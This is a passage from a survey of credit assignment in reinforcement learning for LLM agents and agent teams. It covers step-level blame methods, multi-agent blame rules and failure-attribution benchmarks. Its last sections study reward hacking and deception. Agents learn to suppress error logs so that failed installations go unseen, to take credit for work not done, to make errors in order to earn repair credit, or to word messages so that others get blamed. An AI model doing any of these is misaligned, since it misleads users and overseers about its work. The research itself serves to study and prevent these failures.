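Zhan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using the same data, rewards and simulated tools throughout. They scored the tool calls and the final summary separately, then trained one model on a single advantage computed from the total and another on two advantages, one for each part. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separate advantages raised success by 2.53 points on held-out tasks like those in training and by 9.15 points on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. Separation removes both undeserved penalties and undeserved rewards, so the gain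 reflects both changes. However, a tool call that leads to a bad answer is no longer penalised for it unless the tool-call score reflects the fault.

### Finding the responsible step

Liu and colleagues use a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps, to find the first wrong step in a failed attempt. The steps before it get a partial reward, and only that step and later ones can count as failure. This suits mathematics, where steps that build on an error are usually worthless. But an agent that uses tools can act sensibly after its first error, and can correct it.

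The main example in Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, shows the difficulty. A user wants item A and insists on paying by gift card only. The agent then takes five steps:

1. It selects item B, which has the identifier K72.
2. It checks whether K72 is in stock.
3. It keeps using K72 after the mismatch has come into view.
4. It switches back to item A.
5. It pays by credit card.

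Penalising everything after the first error would penalise the stock check and even the repair. Limiting the penalty to steps that handle the wrong item would still penalise the stock check, although the agent had no sign at that point that anything was wrong.

Diao and colleagues call their method ECHO, for Error-Chain-Aware Optimization. It sorts such steps into four events, each tied to one requirement of the task. A *new error* breaks a requirement even though the agent had the information to avoid it, and does not just continue an earlier fault. Steps 1 and 5 are new errors. An *inherited consequence*, like the stock check in step 2, carries an earlier fault forward before the agent can see it. In a *missed correction*, such as step 3, the agent can see the fault and could take a permitted action to address it, but does not. A *successful correction* responds to a visible fault and restores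 the requirement or a precondition for it. A tool result must confirm this, and the agent gets no credit for only claiming a fix. Step 4 is a successful correction if the item really changes.

The same kinds of event occurred in attempts by the untrained Qwen3 models. In a simulated car, the agent tried to set the cruise control and was told that it had to start the engine first. It sent the same command again, which is a missed correction. In another task, an agent had, in an earlier session, deleted a note about the user's career. When the user later asked where that career had begun, the agent searched its memory and found nothing. The search was reasonable and failed only because of the earlier deletion, so it counts as an inherited consequence.

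### Judging a decision on what the agent could see

Anyone who has read the whole attempt knows that K72 was the wrong item, and may count that against the stock check. Diao and colleagues call this *hindsight leakage*. To prevent it, they give a language model two jobs. As a reviewer of the full attempt, it proposes possible events, traces how errors spread and looks for proof of repairs. As a judge of single decisions, it is given only the context available to the agent before the action, the action itself and the tool descriptions, without its own earlier proposals. Each attempt gets up to eight such judgements, with six slots for actions the reviewer proposed and two for other actions, in case the reviewer missed something.

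With fixed settings, the verdict on a decision cannot depend on what happened afterwards. If the evidence is limited or contradictory, the judge gives no verdict, and the step gets only the ordinary final score.

This standard could wrongly excuse an agent that never opens the page where the mismatch appears, because that agent never misses a visible correction. The initial choice of item still counts as a new error if the agent had enough information to avoid it, and the final score still penalises a wrong purchase. But ECHO adds no local penalty for failing to look if the agent had no reason to expect a problem, and the judge has to decide whether it had one.

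The judge also makes mistakes, so Diao and colleagues filter its verdicts by category. They define six categories by splitting each of the three events that carry rewards or penalties according to whether the evidence is explicit or needs interpretation. Two people check a sample from each category, and ECHO uses the category only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is at most 10%. The minimum sample is 50, and a single error in a sample that small disqualifies the category. The limit applies to a category's average error rate on the sampled tasks, so any single verdict may still be wrong, and the limit may stop holding as training changes the agent's behaviour.

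### Dividing the penalty and limiting credit for repairs

Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the agent's use of the wrong item. If each paid the full price, ECHO would charge one consequence twice, and an agent that took ten steps to notice could pay for it ten times. ECHO gives each consequence $c$ a size $M_c$, which is the weight of the broken requirement multiplied by a severity of ½ if the damage is reversible and 1 if it is lasting. The responsible steps split this size equally. The weight of a new error or missed correction $e$ is then

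$$\ell_e = \kappa\,\iota_e + (1-\kappa)\sum_c M_c\,a_{ec},$$

where $a_{ec}$ is the step's share of consequence $c$, and $\iota_e$ is 1 if the step was a bad decision in its own right. With $\kappa = 0.25$, the value in the experiments, a bad decision costs 0.25 even if it does no damage.

Suppose the task has only two requirements, the right item and the gift card, with a weight of 0.5 each. The wrong item was a reversible error, so its size is 0.25, and steps 1 and 3 split that equally, at 0.125 each. If both count as bad decisions, each has a weight of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125, or about 0.34. The credit card payment is final, so its size is 0.5 and step 5 has a weight of 0.625. These weights leave out a factor of up to 1.5 for errors that spread to other requirements. ECHO then scales the weights so that an attempt's penalties never total more than 0.5.

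Repairs earn credit by a similar formula, which would give step 4 about 0.22, more than the 0.13 that step 1 loses after scaling. The wrong choice and its repair would together produce a net gain, and the agent might learn to make mistakes in order to fix them. ECHO therefore limits the credit for repairing one's own error to half of the penalty for that error, here about 0.07. An agent that repairs a fault with a confirmed outside cause gets full credit.

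| Step | Event | ECHO's correction | Total push per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selects the wrong item | New error | −0.13 | −1.65 |
| 2. Checks its stock | Inherited consequence | 0 | −1.00 |
| 3. Carries on with it | Missed correction | −0.13 | −1.65 |
| 4. Restores the right item | Successful correction | +0.07 | −0.67 |
| 5. Pays by credit card | New error | −0.24 | −2.19 |

The last column adds the final score. It assumes five steps of equal length and a failed attempt in a group where half the attempts succeed, so GRPO gives every token −1. ECHO keeps that penalty and adds its own corrections. The stock check is penalised exactly as much as under plain GRPO, and even the repair is still penalised on balance. So ECHO penalises the faulty steps more than the others, but it does not remove the misattributed penalty from the stock check. The shared penalty disappears only when every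 attempt in the group gets the same score. In that case, the stock check is neither penalised nor reinforced, and the repair is reinforced.

Diao and colleagues prove that, under their settings, an agent's own errors and repairs can never add up to a positive local objective. They assume that the judge attributes errors correctly. If the judge mistakes the agent's own error for an outside fault, the cap does not apply and the repair gets full credit.

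Even with perfect attribution, the proof does not guarantee good behaviour, as Diao and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose that a single parameter makes both an error and its repair more likely, and that each starts with even odds. The expected update from ECHO's corrections is then

$$-\frac{D}{4} + \frac{\eta D H}{8},$$

where $D$ is the penalty for the error, $\eta$ is the share of it available for repairs, and $H$ is how much more sensitive the repair is to the parameter than the error is. With $\eta = 0.5$, the update turns positive once $H$ exceeds 4, and training makes the error more common although the cap holds.

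The equal shares are a convention. A failed attempt with two errors leaves the same record whether either error alone would have caused the failure or both were needed, so nobody can work out the true shares from a single attempt. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this and choose equal division as a neutral rule.

### ECHO's results

Diao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 92 retail and airline tasks from τ²-Bench. Each model went through 75 updates, with 12 tasks per update and eight attempts per task, for a total of 7,200 attempts. Judging each attempt took up to nine calls to Kimi-K2.6 Thinking, or up to 64,800 calls per model.

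ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks at both model sizes. On the sixth, ACEBench-Agent, it trailed the best competing agent by 0.87 points at 4B and 0.62 at 8B. Its largest leads, 8.12 and 5.57 points, were on ToolSandbox, which was not used in training. Other teams had trained the competing agents with their own methods, so these leads are weak evidence about the effect of credit assignment.

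A comparison of four reward rules on the 8B model is more informative. One rule used only the final reward. The other three added a penalty for one random error, for the first error and for every error, respectively.

| Training of the 8B model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3) | 26.44 | 28.88 |
| Final reward only | 31.05 | 40.41 |
| Best simple rule | 37.79 (first error) | 44.75 (every error) |
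| ECHO | 40.56 | 49.17 |

ECHO beat the final reward alone by 9.51 points on τ²-Bench. Penalising the first error accounted for 6.74 of those points, and the finer distinctions accounted for the other 2.77. On BFCL-v3, a test of function calling over several turns, the finer distinctions account for about half of the gain. The three simple rules gave inconsistent results. All of them did worse than the final reward alone on the BFCL-v3 tasks where a needed function is missing, so blaming the wrong steps can be worse than blaming none in particular. ECHO did better than the final reward on those tasks, but one or another of the simple rules did best on several other groups of tasks.

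Removing any one of four components lowered the score on both benchmarks. Removing the separate judgement on visible information caused the largest drop, which supports the concern about hindsight. Removing the cap on repair credit caused the smallest, perhaps because few agents learned within 75 updates to gain credit by making mistakes and then repairing them.

Diao and colleagues also compared five judges by their accuracy on 100 manually checked samples and by how well the resulting agents performed. A judge's own skill with tools was a poor predictor of its agent's performance. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored higher than Kimi-K2.6 Thinking on a tool-use benchmark, but the agent trained with Kimi as the judge did 1.24 points better. The accuracy test covered the judges' verdicts before the filter removed unreliable categories. With only 100 samples, a measured accuracy can be off by up to ten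 points either way, so the test can hardly rank two good judges, though it can identify a poor one.

### Hindsight and sibling attempts

Other methods estimate a step's contribution without asking a judge who was responsible. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask how much likelier an action looks once the outcome is known. Their method, HCAPO, values action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ at

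$$Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R$ is the final reward, $\gamma$ a discount factor and $T$ the length of the attempt. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares $h$, the action's probability given the successful outcome, with the action's ordinary probability. Earlier hindsight methods train an extra model to estimate $h$, as *GraphHCA* (2026) notes. Tan and colleagues instead put the outcome into the language model's prompt and have the model rescore its past actions.

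With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. These gains are large, but probably little of the improvement comes from not penalising sound steps in failed attempts. If failure earns a reward of 0, then $Q_t$ is 0 for every step of a failed attempt, whatever the ratio, so the method distinguishes useful steps from useless ones only in successful attempts. A safeguard removes negative hindsight scores from successful attempts but not from failed ones.

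The ratio is also a rough estimate, because Tan and colleagues replace its denominator with the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt. An action that the model can easily predict with or without hindsight can therefore score well even if it did not help.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *CRAFT*, use the other attempts in the same GRPO group, which they call siblings. They compare the model with a "teacher", which is the same model with extra information such as a hint or a successful attempt in its prompt. For position $t$ in attempt $i$, they calculate

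$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_t^{(j)} A^{(j)} - A^{(i)},$$

where $A^{(j)}$ is the advantage of sibling $j$. The weight $w_t^{(j)}$ is larger when the teacher likes the sibling's token at that position more than the model does. The result estimates how much better the group does when it follows the teacher than this attempt did. Training already produces the siblings, so the estimate costs almost nothing extra.

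But sibling attempts reach the same token position after generating different text. The fortieth token may belong to a search query in one attempt and to the final answer in another. Meng and Chen therefore call the estimate exact for the group but only approximate for a single attempt. Applying the group estimate to a single attempt relies on an assumption that holds exactly at the first token and less well at later ones.

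The obvious way to check such scores is to return to a step, take a different action and see what happens. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, did this for 172 steps in ALFWorld. Zhang restored the situation at each step, tried the original action and four alternatives, and let the same model finish the task each time. Each action was run 16 times in each of two independent sets, for 27,520 runs in all. The two sets agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.736, but much less on their order, with a rank correlation of 0.330. Even 80 runs per step in each set therefore did not reliably show which steps mattered most. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

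Zhang then compared two kinds of credit score with replayed effects from an earlier, smaller set of runs. Scores from a language-model judge had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the effects within an attempt, which is weak but probably not due to chance. Scores adapted from HCAPO had a median correlation of 0.019, which chance could easily explain. The judge was not ECHO's and did not use ECHO's rules, so the result does not directly apply to ECHO.

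Zhang also used the scores to choose which step to change in 30 failed attempts. Replacing the action at the step with the lowest hindsight credit raised success by 8.54 points compared with repeating the original action there. The gain over changing a randomly chosen step was only 3.33 points, and the uncertainty interval included zero. Much of the benefit may have come from trying a better action at some step, and the scores may have added little by selecting which one. A method like this can therefore improve an agent without identifying the step that caused the failure.

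## Teams of agents in which the wrong member is blamed

Developers often split a task among several agents, such as a planner, a researcher and a writer, and score only the joint result. When one agent's mistake makes the team fail, the shared score also penalises the agents that did their work properly.

### What a shared reward teaches

Suppose three agents produce a sales report. The first asks for last year's figure. The second reads the wrong row of a table and passes on a false figure, and the third calculates the growth rate from it in good faith. The team scores 1 for a correct report, 0 for no report and −1 for a wrong one, so all three get −1. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) points out that a shared reward does not show what each agent contributed.

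The *difference reward* is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one agent had taken a default action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Wolpert and Tumer from 2001 for the idea. With $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ for that agent's default, it is

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)).$$

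The result depends heavily on the default:

| Agent | Shared reward | Difference reward, default is to do nothing | Difference reward, default is to do the job properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, asks for the figure | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second, passes on a false one | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Third, uses it in good faith | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the default is to do nothing, the difference reward penalises all three agents, because the incorrect report would not have been produced if any one of them had done nothing. It singles out the second agent only if the default is competent work.

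The choice of default affects blame more than training. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose the second agent passes on a false figure in 40% of attempts and the third cannot tell when the figure is false. Under the shared reward, a correct calculation by the third agent earns 0.2 on average and an arithmetic slip earns −1, a gap of 1.2. Under the difference reward with competent work as the default, a correct calculation always earns 0. A slip earns −2 if the figure was right and 0 if it was false, which averages −1.2, so the gap is again 1.2.

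The third agent's misattributed penalties are therefore noise, but they are frequent, since the shared reward penalises 40% of its correct calculations. Adding teammates who can fail would increase the noise. The difference reward never penalises a correct calculation, but it also doesn't penalise a miscalculation that coincides with a false figure. Either error alone would have spoiled the report, and the but-for test fails in such cases.

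A shared reward can do lasting damage if an agent can opt out. If 60% of the figures are false, writing the report earns −0.2 on average and declining earns 0, so the third agent learns to decline, which is sensible while the figures are so poor. But once it always declines, the team scores 0 whatever the second agent does, so the second agent no longer has a reason to improve.

### COMA

Difference rewards require a separate simulation for each agent, to find out what would have happened under its default. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), Foerster and colleagues replace these simulations with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a central *critic*, a model that predicts the team's return $Q(s,a)$ from the full situation and everyone's actions. Agent $i$, which observes $o_i$, then gets the advantage

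$$A_i = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid o_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i)).$$

The sum is the critic's average estimate of the return if agent $i$ drew a new action from its own policy while the other agents' actions stayed the same. This average replaces the default action, so nobody has to choose one.

In the example with 40% false figures, the second agent's average reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so its advantage is −1.2 for a false figure and +0.8 for a right one. Once the third agent has a false figure, every calculation it might make leads to a reward of −1, so its advantage is 0.

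These numbers are reliable only if the critic is accurate. A critic trained on few examples of a mistake may attribute it to the wrong agent. The sum also runs over every action the agent could have taken, which is feasible for a game with a dozen moves but not for an agent that writes free text.

### Degrees of responsibility

Difference rewards ask whether one agent alone could have changed the outcome. When nobody could have, Chockler and Halpern use a graded measure. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on an agent, that agent's *degree of responsibility* is

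$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Chockler and Halpern's example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. An agent that is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and about 1.8 in the landslide, rather than to 1 as shares would, so a developer who used them as penalties would penalise one outcome more than once. They also don't account for whether an agent acted in good faith. In the sales report, all three agents have a degree of 1 because the wrong report depended on each of them.

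Chockler and Halpern account for good faith with a separate measure, *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew before it acted. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. He alone is responsible for the death, to degree 1, but each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the third agent had good reason to be 95% sure that the sales figure was right, its degree of blame for the wrong report would be 0.05.

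*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that degrees of responsibility match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) objects that such measures leave out intention, alternative actions and how much was at stake. A more practical difficulty for training is that someone has to decide what a language model knew, or should have known, when it acted.

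### What a blame rule cannot do

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that divide up a team's shortfall, meaning the gap between its expected return and the best return it could have achieved. They prove that no rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
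- *Symmetry*: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- *Invariance*: an agent that contributes nothing to it gets no blame.
- *Performance monotonicity*: an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy under which the team does at least as well, if the others carry on as before.

The best-known way to divide a joint result is the *Shapley value*. Let $\Delta_S$ be what the team would gain if the agents in a subset $S$ switched to their best policies and the others did not. In a team of $n$, agent $i$'s blame is

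$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S\big),$$

which is the average extra gain from correcting agent $i$ over every order in which the agents could be corrected. The Shapley value meets the first three conditions, so it must fail the fourth.

In an invented example, an editor can either recheck a writer's work or trust it. With a sloppy writer, the team scores 6 points if the editor rechecks and 5 if it trusts. With a careful writer, the team scores 7 if the editor rechecks and 10 if it trusts. The writer is sloppy, so the editor should recheck. The editor's Shapley blame is the average of the points its choice loses with the actual writer and the points the same choice would lose with a careful one. For rechecking, that gives ½(6 − 6) + ½(10 − 7) = 1.5, and for trusting, ½(6 − 5) + ½(10 − 10) = 0.5. The editor gets three times as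 much blame for the choice that helps the team, and if training minimised this blame, the editor would stop rechecking.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same fault in a gridworld where one agent can override another's moves. When the overriding agent responded optimally to its partner's actual behaviour, the Shapley value did not assign it the least blame.

In a second test, four agents all make the wrong choice, and at least $m$ of them have to change it before the team succeeds. The total blame, as a multiple of the shortfall, follows from the definitions:

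| Agents that must change | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

*Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have gained for the team on its own, much like a difference reward whose default is the agent's best policy. The total blame is four times the shortfall if any agent could have fixed the problem alone, and zero if two or more had to act together. The *Banzhaf index* is like the Shapley value but weights all subsets equally, and it can also assign too much blame. *Average participation*, Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule, never assigns more blame than the shortfall and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it leaves about a quarter of the blame unassigned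 when two agents have to change together, and most of it when three or four do.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider how to assign blame when nobody knows exactly how the agents behave. A rule is *Blackstone-consistent* if it never gives an agent more blame under uncertainty than it would with full knowledge. The name refers to the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their experiments, such a rule assigned less blame as uncertainty grew. They warn that blaming too little also has drawbacks, because agents that are never penalised for bad behaviour may keep it up. A rule that blames nobody satisfies all their conditions except efficiency.

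### Finding the culprit in language-model teams

These rules need a model of what the team would have done otherwise. Developers usually have only a log of messages for a team of language models, so researchers have asked other language models to read the log and identify the agent at fault.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams that had tried to answer practical questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. The goal is to identify the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

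The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Because the teams in the benchmark vary so much, later work reports results separately for a hand-built team and for automatically generated ones.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this task. To make the training labels, they gave another language model the log of a failed run and the correct answer. It proposed a small correction to each action in turn, starting from the first, and the team reran everything after that action. They labelled the first action whose correction led to success as the decisive error. They also corrupted single steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, since they knew which step was at fault. The two methods yielded more than 2,000 training examples.

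The replay labels may be wrong. The later steps involve chance, so a rerun can succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. Because the search stops at the first success, it would tend to blame too early a step.

Two papers from October 2026 report the best step-level results on Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces information backwards from the final failure and uses a language model to identify which repair would have prevented it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs between steps to determine whether the receiver misread correct information or accurately passed on an error. The table gives accuracy when the method does not see the correct answer.

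| Method | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The methods use different underlying models, so the table doesn't show which design is best. BLADE's model reached 24.1% and 50.0% at step level when it simply read the whole log, which suggests that much of the progress since 2025 comes from the models rather than the methods built around them.

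Artificial errors are far easier to find. When researchers planted errors in a newer set of runs from the same hand-built team design, BLADE found the right step 80.9% of the time. Results on planted errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles a team's own mistakes.

Incomplete logs explain some of the failures. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to judge reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including some from a single agent with several modules. Their best method that only reads the record found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%, compared with about 54% and 17% when given only the agents' outputs. Allowing the method to rerun the system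 raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

### Should the source or the verifier take the blame?

Chen, Wang and colleagues also use a different rule for blame from Who&When. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When blames the first agent because its error came first, while Chen, Wang and colleagues blame the fact-checker because the team could still have recovered until then.

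Both rules are reasonable for debugging, where a person wants to know which part to repair, but using either to assign penalties would wrongly excuse one of the two agents. Suppose the source errs in 20% of attempts and the verifier misses half of those errors, so the team fails in 10% of attempts. Penalising only the source gives the verifier no reason to check, while penalising only the verifier gives the source no reason to avoid inventing facts. Either agent could have prevented each of these failures, so penalising both for the full loss gives each the right incentive, although it counts the loss twice. Under the Shapley value, each agent receives half the penalty. ECHO, the method that separates new errors from missed corrections, would also penalise both.

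For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a sound approach. The paper concludes that several answers are often defensible, and that benchmarks with a single correct answer make language models look worse than they are. When the researchers asked a model to judge the same log several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views.

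This is a defence of the models, but not of using their verdicts as penalties. If competent people disagree about who was at fault, an attributor can match one expert perfectly and still penalise an agent that another expert would clear. In and colleagues rank each step by the share of experts who marked it, and a cautious developer could penalise only the steps that every expert marked. This would be in the spirit of Blackstone's maxim, and it would leave many real errors unpenalised.

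### Running the step again

Reruns can replace some of this judgement with measurement. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) returns to a step in a failed run, has the same agent choose again, and lets the run continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure recurs. Shah built the method for single agents, but the steps could equally belong to different members of a team.

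Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter because a later, decisive step came out differently. Shah therefore blames the *latest* step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment. In the case of the invented fact, that would be the verifier's step, if the verifier sometimes catches such errors. AgenTracer looks for the earliest correction that works, so it would blame the source. The two replay methods can therefore blame different agents in the same log, even if neither makes a mistake.

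Resampling also misses consistent errors. An agent that always reads the wrong row will do so in every rerun, so the failure rate doesn't change and the agent appears blameless. AgenTracer's method can detect this error because it substitutes a corrected action.

For failures that need two errors at once, Shah estimates Shapley values by rerunning the task with different sets of steps held fixed. In an artificial test where two of three steps had to go wrong for the task to fail, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two and almost nothing to the third. The correct total was 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases where the answer was known.

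Testing each step of a 20-step failure with 16 reruns takes 320 partial runs. A Shapley estimate using ten random orderings of the steps would take more than 3,000. Even that may be too few, since Haiyue Zhang's much larger set of replays left the effects of most steps unclear. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools, because a rerun with real ones might issue a second refund. BLADE, by contrast, only reads logs, and Guo and colleagues put its cost at about $1.90 for 1,228 failures.

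### Is this accurate enough to set penalties?

A person debugging a team can check a suggested culprit and discard a bad suggestion, but a training algorithm applies every penalty it gets. With EMFA's accuracy on the hand-built team, 26 penalties in 100 would fall on the wrong agent, and 67 in 100 on the wrong step.

Penalising only the agent the attributor blames may still be better than a shared penalty, which falls on every innocent member of a failed team. Suppose one of the five agents in the hand-built team is at fault in each failure, and the attributor's mistakes fall evenly on the other four. The guilty agent is then blamed 74% of the time and each innocent one 6.5% of the time. The difference, 0.675, plays the same role as Youden's index for a verifier. It is well above zero, so training should still move in the right direction.

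The argument depends on the mistakes being random, and they probably aren't. In a case that Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe, a team reported the wrong sales region because its web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2. A small, untrained model blamed the coding agent at step 6, where an error was visible. An attributor that regularly mistakes the symptom for the source would keep penalising the agents whose work shows the errors. Those agents could then learn to hide errors or to word their messages so that someone else looks responsible. A shared reward is noisier, but it doesn't reward an agent for shifting blame.

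BLADE's results show that its local verdicts are far from a safe basis for penalties. When it judged that an agent had mishandled its source, that step was the decisive error in 59.5% of cases with planted errors, but in only 11.9% of cases on Who&When. Many of the other steps it flagged may have contained real mistakes that did not decide the outcome. Guo and colleagues intend the method for debugging after a failure.

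The practical gains so far have come from giving teams advice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave each team AgenTracer's explanation of its failure before the next attempt, which improved the results of three existing systems by 4.8% to 14.2% over three rounds. A team can ignore bad advice, and the advice does not change the agents' policies.

Some researchers have proposed using attributions as training signals. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) suggests finding the first harmful message with a binary search and crediting any later message that tries to repair the damage. The search needs few checks, but it assumes that once a team goes wrong, it stays wrong. If an early error is repaired and another follows, the search may miss the first one. *AgenTracer* questions the reliability of the rewards in an earlier system, CollabUIAgents, in which a language model gives each agent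 a reward of 0 or 1 after every interaction.

Other training methods avoid naming a culprit. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each component of a system by rerunning the components that come after it. Another method judges the agents that design a team by the average outcome of runs branching from each of their decisions. Both measure what a decision leads to, much as a difference reward does, and both need extra runs. AgenTracer, EMFA, BLADE and Causal Agent Replay have not been tested as a way to penalise the agents they blame, so their accuracy figures do not show whether such training would help a team or teach its members to avoid suspicion.

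## Human raters who misjudge the cause or blame the machine

People who supply rewards have much the same problem as a language model that reads a log to find what caused a harm. They see part of what happened and have to guess the rest. Some also have a reason to blame the machine, because they may be at fault themselves if it is not.

### Scoring what the rater can infer

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who compare two attempts without seeing either in full. Let $\vec s$ be the true sequence of states in an attempt and $G(\vec s)$ its true return. The rater sees only observations $\vec o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which gives the probability of each sequence that could have produced them. The attempt's score is the return the rater expects,

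$$\hat G(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s),$$

and the rater prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\hat G(\vec o_1) - \hat G(\vec o_2))}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

Standard preference training treats the rater's estimate $\hat G$ as if it were the true value $G$, so the policy learns to produce attempts that look good to the rater. The rater overestimates an attempt by $\max(0, \hat G - G)$ and underestimates it by $\max(0, G - \hat G)$. An underestimate is a misattributed penalty if the rater made it because they suspected a fault the system did not commit, and an overestimate is a wrongful excuse if they made it because they missed a real fault.

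Lang and colleagues define two ways training can then go wrong. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, raters overestimate it more than a reference policy and score it at least as highly. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than the reference policy but its true return is lower, so it has given up real value to look better. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that training favours must show at least one of these failures relative to the best policy.

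### Hidden failures and needless proof

In their main example, an agent has to install drivers and then CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics processors. The rater reads a log file, where the ordinary installation command records both success and failure. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log ends after the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped there.

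A visible failure is worth 5 less than stopping after the drivers. A hidden one is worth $5 + r$ less, where $r$ is the extra cost to a user who does not know about the problem. Let $p_H$ be the rater's suspicion, on seeing a log that ends after the drivers, that the agent hid a failure. Such a log costs the agent $p_H(5 + r)$, so hiding a failure pays whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If $r = 5$, the threshold is one half. When the rater's suspicion is 20%, the agent's penalty for a hidden failure is 2 instead of 5, although the actual harm is 10. The agent therefore learns to discard the error messages.

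A more suspicious rater creates the opposite problem. Suppose the installation will probably fail, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. If the rater's suspicion is 60%, the agent receives a penalty of 6 for stopping, although nothing went wrong, and only 5 for a visible failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation anyway, because the attempt proves that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, and the penalty that causes it is an extreme case of misattribution, since the failure never happened.

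Raters can also misjudge an agent when success leaves no trace. In a companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a mathematics library. The ordinary NumPy command logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose version also logs success, but users dislike the clutter. Suppose NumPy installs successfully 80% of the time and the clutter carries a penalty of 1. By Lang and colleagues' formula, the agent learns to stop after Python and take credit for work it did not do if the rater puts the chance of a quiet success above 60%, and to use the verbose command if the rater puts it below 60%. It never learns the quiet installation, which is the best choice.

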